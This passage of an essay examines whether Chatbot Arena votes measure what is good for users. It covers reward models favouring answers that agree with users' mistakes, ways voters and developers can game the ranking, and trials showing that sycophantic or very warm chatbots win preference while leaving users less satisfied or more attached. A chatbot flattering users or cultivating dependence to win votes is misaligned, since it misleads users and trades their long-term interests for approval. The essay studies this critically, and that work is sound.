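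Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, had a chatbot write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made the chatbot agree with the mistake more often, and on the rest it made the chatbot agree less often.

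Training experiments have also had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The chatbot was already sycophantic when that stage began, so votes can't be the only cause. Using the reward model from that training to choose among drafts made an earlier Claude model less likely to give in to users' wrong answers.

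Bhattacharjee and colleagues watched a bias grow during training, although it came from an AI judge, not from voters. They picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading rules that favored each value or its opposite. They trained a small Llama model under each set of rules. After 10 training steps, the models trained under rules favoring the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained under the opposite rules. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points (40 versus 37 percent). It grew far less than in the simplest version of the formula.

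Arena's votes may be riskier to train on than votes from people who did not write the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to favor the answer that agrees with it. Arena collects all its votes this way. The large margin for invalid moral claims in its data fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it is correct. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to people who did not write the prompts and see whether they choose the flattering answer less often.

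## Can voters and developers game the ranking?

People who vote for a flattering answer usually do prefer it, but others may try to manipulate the ranking because a high rank is valuable. Voters can vote against their real opinion. Developers can choose which models to enter and which results to publish, or train a model specifically to win votes. Some of these tactics make the ranking an inaccurate measure of what people prefer, while others leave it accurate about preferences but make it a worse guide to what is good for people.

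### Voting against one's real opinion

Strategic voting means voting against one's real opinion to move a ranking. The obvious way on Arena is to vote for a favorite model whenever it appears. Arena hides the names, but voters can sometimes recognize a model from its answers. This approach is slow, though. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that with more than 190 models on the site, any one model appeared in only about 1 percent of battles.

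Voters can also raise a model's rank by voting in battles between two other models. Suppose Model A wins 48 percent of its battles against Model B and 60 percent against Model C, while B wins 52 percent against A and 60 percent against C. When every pair counts equally, models rank by their average win rate, so B leads with 56 percent to A's 54. Now suppose B and C have met 100 times, and supporters of A judge the next ten battles between them and vote for C every time. B has then won 60 of 110 battles against C, or 55 percent. Its average falls to 53 percent, which puts A in first place.

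Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models. They could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes by voting strategically in every battle, even those without the target model. In one simulation, rigged votes lifted Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, ran similar simulations and worked with Arena's developers on defenses. The simulated attackers voted only when the target model appeared. They needed 696 votes to lift Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first, and 3,127 to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first. Casting those 3,127 votes took about 206,000 prompts, which are easier to notice than the votes themselves. Models with few votes were easier to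 move. The last-placed model, which had 2,443 votes, rose four places after 381 dishonest votes. New models are probably most exposed just after they arrive, when they have few votes and Arena shows them often.

Careless voters can also move a ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10 percent of 55,000 stored votes with random ones and tracked three models. One rose five places, one fell five, and the third did not move. Random votes don't favor any model, so these shifts are noise, which matters less in a ranking with millions of votes.

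### Adding copies and choosing questions

Fleisig and colleagues described two more tactics that work even if every vote is honest. Both exploit how a model's score averages its results over all its opponents and all the questions people ask.

Strategic nomination means entering extra models to help a different one. Suppose A wins 48 percent of its battles against B, 70 percent against C and 50 percent against D, an average of 56. B wins 52 percent against A, 60 against C and 65 against D, an average of 59, so B ranks higher. If someone enters two more copies of C, A's average rises to 62 percent while B's stays at 59, and A ranks above B even though voters' preferences haven't changed.

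Strategic prompting means asking questions that suit one model. If model A writes unusually good Hungarian, its supporters can ask many questions in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. Each vote is sincere, but together they give Hungarian too much weight in the ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues tested all three tactics on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. The table shows the largest gain for any model.

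| Tactic | Limit in the simulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, choosing the most useful vote each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | 10 copies and 10,000 prompts | 45 places |

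The 45-place gain is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined nomination with prompting, and nomination alone usually gained a model between one and seven places. But many models could rise two or three places even if strategic votes made up less than 2 percent of the total. The easiest models to move sat just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, because a few points were enough to pass several of them.

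All of these results come from simulations on stored data. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move a live ranking, and their main results on voting assume that manipulators know which models they are looking at. The estimated gains from prompting are probably too high as well. The researchers added copies of old battles in each model's best language, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. Some models had probably just been lucky in those few battles and would do worse on new questions in the same language.

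Leaderboards with more votes are also harder to manipulate. When the researchers varied the number of votes, the number of manipulations needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. Two percent of the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text ranking would be about 184,000. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are much easier to manipulate.

### Defenses

Before these studies appeared, Arena already used bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, looked for unusual voting patterns and threw out votes when an answer named its model. After Huang and colleagues warned it in August 2024, it also began adding another bot check and logins, though registration is still optional.

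Zhao and colleagues tested the live site in October 2024. Their program entered 100 prompts and voted on the answers, and the bot checks did not stop it. It voted "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking, and 100 ties among some 2 million votes would hardly have changed it. The test shows that an automated voter could get past the checks at the time, but not that it could have cast the thousands of votes needed to change a leading model's rank without Arena noticing.

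When Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to rig its votes. The temptation has probably grown since, because people can now bet on the ranking. According to Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, the betting site Polymarket is taking bets on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. A bettor could profit from a false ranking even if Arena corrected it just after noon. Castle compares this to a song that briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026, before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved it down to fourth. Another betting site had already paid out on the original chart. Nobody has shown that bettors bought the streams, and Castle gives no example of bettors rigging Arena.

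Defenses can make rigging expensive, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none can stop an attacker who hires enough real people. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for people whose votes always help one model, and stopping visitors from viewing many battles without voting.

The other two tactics need different remedies. To counter nomination, Arena could refuse to list many similar models at once. It could also give more weight to wins by highly ranked models, so that adding weak models has less effect. In the simulation, this weighting cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter strategic prompting, Arena could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, but a language that few visitors use would then count as much as English.

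### Picking the luckiest variant

A developer can also benefit from luck. Near the end of training, it often has several versions of a model that are about equally good. It can enter all of them in Arena's anonymous tests and release the one with the best score.

Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1,500, and each gets enough votes for a margin of error of 10 points, like the current leader's. Chance will put some of them above 1,500 and others below. On average, the highest score is

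true score + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. A margin of 10 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5, so the best of ten will score about 1,508 and the best of 27 about 1,510. In the current top ten, 8 extra points would lift the ninth model to about fourth place, although voters don't like it any more than before.

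Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) brought this practice to wide attention in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google over three months, and none from academic labs.

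The main dispute is over how much this helps. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

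The formula above supports LMArena on this. With 3,000 votes per variant, the best of 50 equally good variants should gain about 14 points by chance. For the best of twenty variants to gain 50 points, their scores would have to vary about four times as much as they would by chance alone. The rest of the variation would have to come from real differences between the variants, and a developer that picks a version people like more isn't distorting the ranking. LMArena makes the same argument and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

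Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because readers look at ranks, and a developer allowed to keep only the better result would have gained four places by luck.

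Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. If a variant gets a lucky score from 2,000 test votes, about half of the excess remains after 2,000 new votes, and a tenth after 18,000. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the bias disappears at once if Arena leaves out the test votes. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, with at most about three variants tested at a time and every score published permanently.

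Even under those rules, a developer could openly release several near-copies and advertise whichever ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 percent. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 and found that a single extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger in rankings with fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts.

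Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. Arena would then lower a model's score whenever it exceeded that of a model its developer had ranked higher. A second copy of a model could never finish above the first, so entering it would bring no advantage. But developers may not know which of their models is better, so they also suggest a version that uses the developer's order only when the models' confidence intervals overlap.

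### Unequal access

Singh and colleagues also argued that Arena gave a few large companies privileges that others lacked. LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could.

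The companies also disagreed about how much of Arena's data went to open models, whose weights anyone can download. LMArena put the share at 40.9 percent and accused its critics of reporting only 8.8 percent. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The critics' paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for models that release only their weights, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

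Some models also appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for one from Reka, a smaller company. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free service, and appearing less often makes a model's score less certain, not necessarily lower. But each appearance gives the developer another real prompt to learn from.

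Retiring models can bias the scores more directly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Meanwhile, prompts in Russian rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but retired early, its score would barely reflect that skill. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

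Arena also earns income from developers, which raises the worry that paying could improve a model's rank. None of these studies reports evidence that it does, and the testing that Singh and colleagues criticized took place before Arena launched its paid service. Paying customers may still gain an advantage without any favoritism, because they can learn more precisely what voters like and adapt their models to it.

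### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were confused because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 2025 article from 404 Media. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not use.

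Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback on AI models, reports that when someone asked this version the time, it replied with several bulleted options, with bold text and emojis, and never answered the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. This is weak evidence about voters in general, because it reflects the judgment of a company that sells an alternative to free votes.

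Arena's voters may have sincerely judged the version they saw. The ranking was misleading because readers thought the score applied to the model they could download. Arena updated its policies in response, but Singh and colleagues still warned that spring that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one a developer offered to the public.

If the listed model and the released one are the same, anyone can check a suspicious rank by collecting new votes from ordinary visitors with ordinary questions. The rank should fall if it came from rigged votes, a variant that scored well by luck, or a large number of questions in Hungarian. These tactics make the ranking wrong about what people prefer, and additional honest votes correct the error. Extra copies of a weak model have to be removed first, because new votes alone wouldn't undo their effect.

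### Training to win votes

Collecting new votes would not reveal that a developer had trained a model to win votes. People really do prefer the model's answers, so it would keep its rank.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such training can achieve. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model, which differed only in whether Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

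The paper describes the change from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. LMArena fairly objected to this figure, since an AI judge on a fixed set of prompts can't show what would happen with human voters on the live site. Some gain on Arena still seems likely, because rankings from this test usually agree closely with Arena's. Visitors' prompts also recur, with 7.3 percent of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

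This kind of training can be good for users, because a model that has seen thousands of real requests may learn what people are asking for and how to explain it clearly. But it can also learn habits that win votes without helping anyone, including flattery. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become fitted to the formats and topics popular on the leaderboard. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, suspected something similar. The Decoder reports that he found a top-ranked Gemini model disappointing in his own use and considered Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower, one of the best. One person's experience can't show that the ranking is wrong for everyone else, but it is what one would expect if some developers had trained for Arena more than others.

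When few developers trained for votes, a higher score was better evidence of a more capable model, because general improvements were the main way to please more voters. Once developers can raise the score directly, it is weaker evidence of qualities that voters don't see. In the Cohere experiment, the model's win rate more than doubled, but its general knowledge did not improve.

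## Does a person's quick choice match what is good for that person later?

Even an unmanipulated vote records only what one person wanted at one moment, and people often regret what they wanted. Social media had the same problem long before chatbots did. Companies tracked what users clicked and watched and showed them more of it, and many users came to regret the time they spent.

### Two selves in one user

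*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, he might well have wanted more, but the host can't tell these two cases apart by looking at the empty bowl.

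One model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user scrolls through a feed one post at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self continues only if it expects to gain more than it would by doing something else. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep her there too long.

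Three numbers describe the feed: the average value of a post to the reflective self (v), the chance after each post that the reflective self still wants more (q), and the chance that a post pulls the impulsive self on to the next one (p). Suppose the time spent on each post would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. At first the reflective self wants to read, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and it gains v − 1 from each. After that it gains nothing, but the impulsive self goes on for another p/(1 − p) posts, each at a cost of 1. Therefore:

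posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Let q be 0.75, so the reflective self wants four posts per visit. Suppose also that posts with more pull are somewhat better.

| Pull (p) | Value of a post (v) | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.30 | 8 | 1.2 |

Reading five posts instead of four leaves the user better off, but reading eight leaves her worse off than reading five. A company that sees only the number of posts read would count both increases as improvements. Once the pull passes about 0.84, a visit does her more harm than good, so her reflective self stops opening the feed, and the company sees one of its heaviest users suddenly quit.

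### From feeds to chatbots

The formulas don't apply to Arena, because they describe how long people keep scrolling. An Arena voter makes one choice between two finished answers, usually about a task she brought herself, and nothing rushes her into the next battle. But her choice may still come from either self, and the vote doesn't show which.

Suppose 100 people in the same position as the woman who quarrelled with her friend compare a comforting answer with a candid one. Sixty of them vote on impulse, and 50 of those pick the comforting answer. The other 40 vote after reflection, and only 10 of them pick it. The comforting answer wins 60 to 40. If following it leaves people 1 unit better off on average, and following the candid answer leaves them 3 units better off, the more popular answer is the worse one. Nobody could tell this from the votes alone, because the result would also be 60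 to 40 if everyone had voted after reflection and 60 of them had needed comfort.

One way to check a person's quick judgment is to ask them again later. In an experiment described in *RLHS* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product and rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning more about how the purchase would turn out. Satisfaction fell significantly if the chatbot had been trained on immediate feedback. Participants rated a version trained on feedback that took outcomes into account marginally lower than that chatbot at first, but higher in hindsight. A vote taken right after the conversation could therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order.

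Companies can also check whether users come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long visit, because the reflective self decides whether to return. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes training a chatbot on users' "love" reactions, found that these quick reactions were positively correlated with long-term retention. This supports quick reactions as a measure if we assume that people return to what is good for them, though the paper warns that a reward model trained on the reactions mainly captures positive tone.

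### Sycophantic chatbots and close relationships

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts covered only single conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans, run to find out what happens over weeks. All the chatbots in these studies were versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version, which the conflict experiments lacked, offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The last two studies added a challenging version that raised counterarguments.

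In study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much each kind of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close than from an AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively. They valued practical advice about equally from both.

In study 2, people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The 391 participants rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognition, with no clear difference in practical advice. The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave people the kinds of support they had said they wanted mostly from friends and family.

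In Study 3, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner of their choice. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

Study 4 lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations. The conversations were about possibly unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because empty approval could do the most damage there. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with either of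 the other chatbots. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups on other measures.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 |
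| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic group became less satisfied because they compared the people in their lives with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well.

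This is modest evidence of harm. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main outcomes showed no effect. The chatbots also didn't differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

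In Study 5, 500 people each had a short conversation about a personal situation with all three chatbots, labeled only A, B and C, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6 percent of the picks, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

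This is close to an Arena battle about a personal problem. The winner was the same kind of chatbot that had left people in study 4 slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But the people choosing here had not taken part in study 4, and nobody followed up with the 273 who chose that chatbot.

### Wanting more, liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can crave something they no longer much enjoy, as some do with gambling or their phones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this happens with chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user.

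The researchers took the open model Llama 3.1 70B and adjusted its internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional or political topics.

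After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A vote on the first day would still have favored the warm versions, but it would have overstated their advantage almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point.

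Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbots. People with warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month even as they felt less understood. They also said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

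Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people's ratings will drift in opposite directions by chance, so this figure alone proves little. The random assignment gives better evidence that warmth contributes to this pattern. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When warm chats about emotions were compared with cold chats about politics, it was one more for every 11 people.

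Warmth made no measurable difference to well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The effect on social health was 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.06. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the emotional chats neither helped nor harmed people, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

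Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and also created the most attachment, while people disliked the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that moderate level. A developer who picks the version people like best at first would therefore tend to move toward the level that creates the most attachment, without evidence that this benefits users.

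### Other trials lasting days or weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of emotional use of chatbots, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

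People spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that the expressive voice group was slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale and 0.11 on a five-point scale. This suggests that appealing chatbots don't always cause dependence, but the adjustment makes the comparison less reliable because the voice itself affected how long people talked. People given personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier but also less dependent than those who chose their own topics, though all these differences are tiny.

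In the trial, heavier users were lonelier, spent less time with other people and showed more signs of dependence. That could be because long chats do harm, or because lonely people chat longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a similar link between heavy use and dependence in data from the live service, where a small number of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. An average over all voters would reveal little about how these users fare.

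In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study how preferences change. Over the 28 days, the share of participants willing to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25 to 32 percent, while the share willing to discuss them with a person fell from 82 to 77 percent. Willingness to discuss them with an AI rose from 32 to 43 percent among those given personal topics, but didn't rise among those given impersonal ones.

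People's liking for a chatbot doesn't always fade with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and each day they found it more useful and felt closer to it. A version that remembered earlier conversations did no better on either measure, and people regretted sharing information with it about as much as with the other versions. Five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

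People also act on the advice they get. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of 2,302 people by the UK AI Security Institute. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent said they followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and 60 percent followed the advice even on severe problems with high stakes.

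Chatbots designed to improve well-being have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small gains in mood and belonging, and less loneliness, among students who used an app called Flourish for six weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress a week later, compared with only filling in questionnaires. The poor results elsewhere may therefore be due more to what developers built those chatbots to do than to chatbots in general. The evidence on companion apps is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being among Character.AI users, but the study was observational and lost most of its participants before the follow-up.

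### The objection from paternalism

People may knowingly choose a chatbot for comfort. Most of those who picked the sycophantic chatbot in study 5 did not claim that it gave better advice. Someone who already has plenty of advice may just want to feel heard for ten minutes by someone who listens without arguing, as a good friend might.

In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated it clearly better than the human, even though a language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had preferred it. People's choices therefore seem to have been informative about what would suit them.

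Later judgments can be wrong too. If a woman phones a friend who hangs up on her, she may regret calling, even though it was a sensible thing to try. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. But a man who says he should have worked instead of chatting may be repeating what his employer thinks of him.

People also don't always regret a choice when they have reason to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude. Ratings were above average for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or take important decisions out of their hands. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted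 false beliefs, probably because the users hadn't noticed. The researchers accept that people may have a lasting desire to defer to a chatbot, and that deferring isn't always harmful.

Researchers' measures also depend on their values. Fang and colleagues count less time with other people as a worse outcome, which may be wrong for someone with a cruel family. Kirk and colleagues count sadness at the end of a conversation as a sign of attachment, but many readers also feel sad when a novel ends. Broad well-being scales can also miss small pleasures. A good film rarely changes anyone's score a month later, but few people would call it worthless.

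If experts could overrule users' choices on the basis of such scales, a small group would decide how everyone else should live. That is a good reason not to replace votes with a single well-being score, but a weaker reason not to measure what happens later, because users could ignore the published results. Developers who train chatbots on quick votes also make a decision for users, including the many who never voted. Some of the evidence against first impressions doesn't depend on researchers' values. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the participants themselves grew less keen on the warm chatbots and keener on the cold ones.

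### When a quick choice is a fair guide

Quick choices are most trustworthy when people benefit right away or soon find out whether the answer worked, as with a birthday toast or a recipe for tonight's dinner. First impressions of usefulness also seem to last longer than first impressions of charm, since the helpfulness ratings of warm and cold chatbots stayed steady over the month. However, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by about a quarter of a point per session relative to political ones.

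A quick choice is a poor guide to what is good for a person later when much of an answer's appeal comes from its warmth, when the outcome depends on other people, or when the person will use the chatbot so often that it changes what they want. In the trials, the more appealing chatbot more often made no measurable difference to people's well-being than harmed it, so a win in the votes gives little reason to expect a benefit.

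If someone will talk to a chatbot every evening, her choice after a month would be better evidence of what is good for her than her choice after the first conversation. But the month of conversations would probably have shifted her preferences toward the chatbot, and her choice alone wouldn't show whether she had learned what suits her or become attached.

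## What changes when people deliberate about chatbots?

A deliberative poll gives people opposing arguments and facts they would never have come across alone, which they don't get from the experience of using a chatbot for a month. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give the same people balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had good conditions for considering it.

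Ordinary polls have much the same weakness as quick votes. Few people have considered whether a chatbot should remember what they told it last month, but most will give an answer if a pollster asks. Participants in a deliberative poll hear the main arguments before giving their final answers. Fishkin also claims that if the participants resemble the rest of the country, their final opinions should be close to what the country would think if everyone had gone through the same process.

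### How the 2023 forum worked

Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums. The October 2023 forum was about how chatbots should behave toward their users. Meta ran it with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the results.

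YouGov, a polling company, first interviewed about 16,300 adults from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third of them, 5,476 people, said they were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Both groups rated a series of proposals, mostly on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

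The people invited then received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with background and arguments for and against each proposal. On 28 and 29 October, participants met by video in small groups, typically of 5 to 12 people. Software moderated the discussions. It gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who hadn't volunteered to speak and intervened when someone was rude. Each group also wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all the groups.

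Afterwards, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed a second survey. The controls had received no briefing and taken part in no discussions.

### Opinions before and after

Participants became more opposed to chatbots doing things without users' knowledge. At first, 43.7 percent of the Americans supported letting chatbots use past conversations to improve the user's experience, even if the user doesn't know about it. After the weekend, support fell to 34.0 percent and opposition rose from 35.7 to 51.8 percent. Opposition to making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user rose from 60.9 to 71.0 percent, while the share with no opinion fell by about half as much.

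Other views hardly changed. The Americans' average rating for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romance, went from 7.50 to 7.55. The Stanford lab counts such results as considered judgments too, because people kept their opinion after hearing the arguments against it. That seems right, so a deliberative poll can be useful even when it changes no opinions, because it shows that people keep their first answer after deliberating.

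Opinions in different countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. The share of Spanish participants who said that chatbots should, in general, be humanlike rose from 37.7 percent before the discussions to 53.7 percent afterwards, while the average rating in Germany on the same question fell from 5.20 to 4.77. But by the end, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that are as humanlike as possible if the user knows about it.

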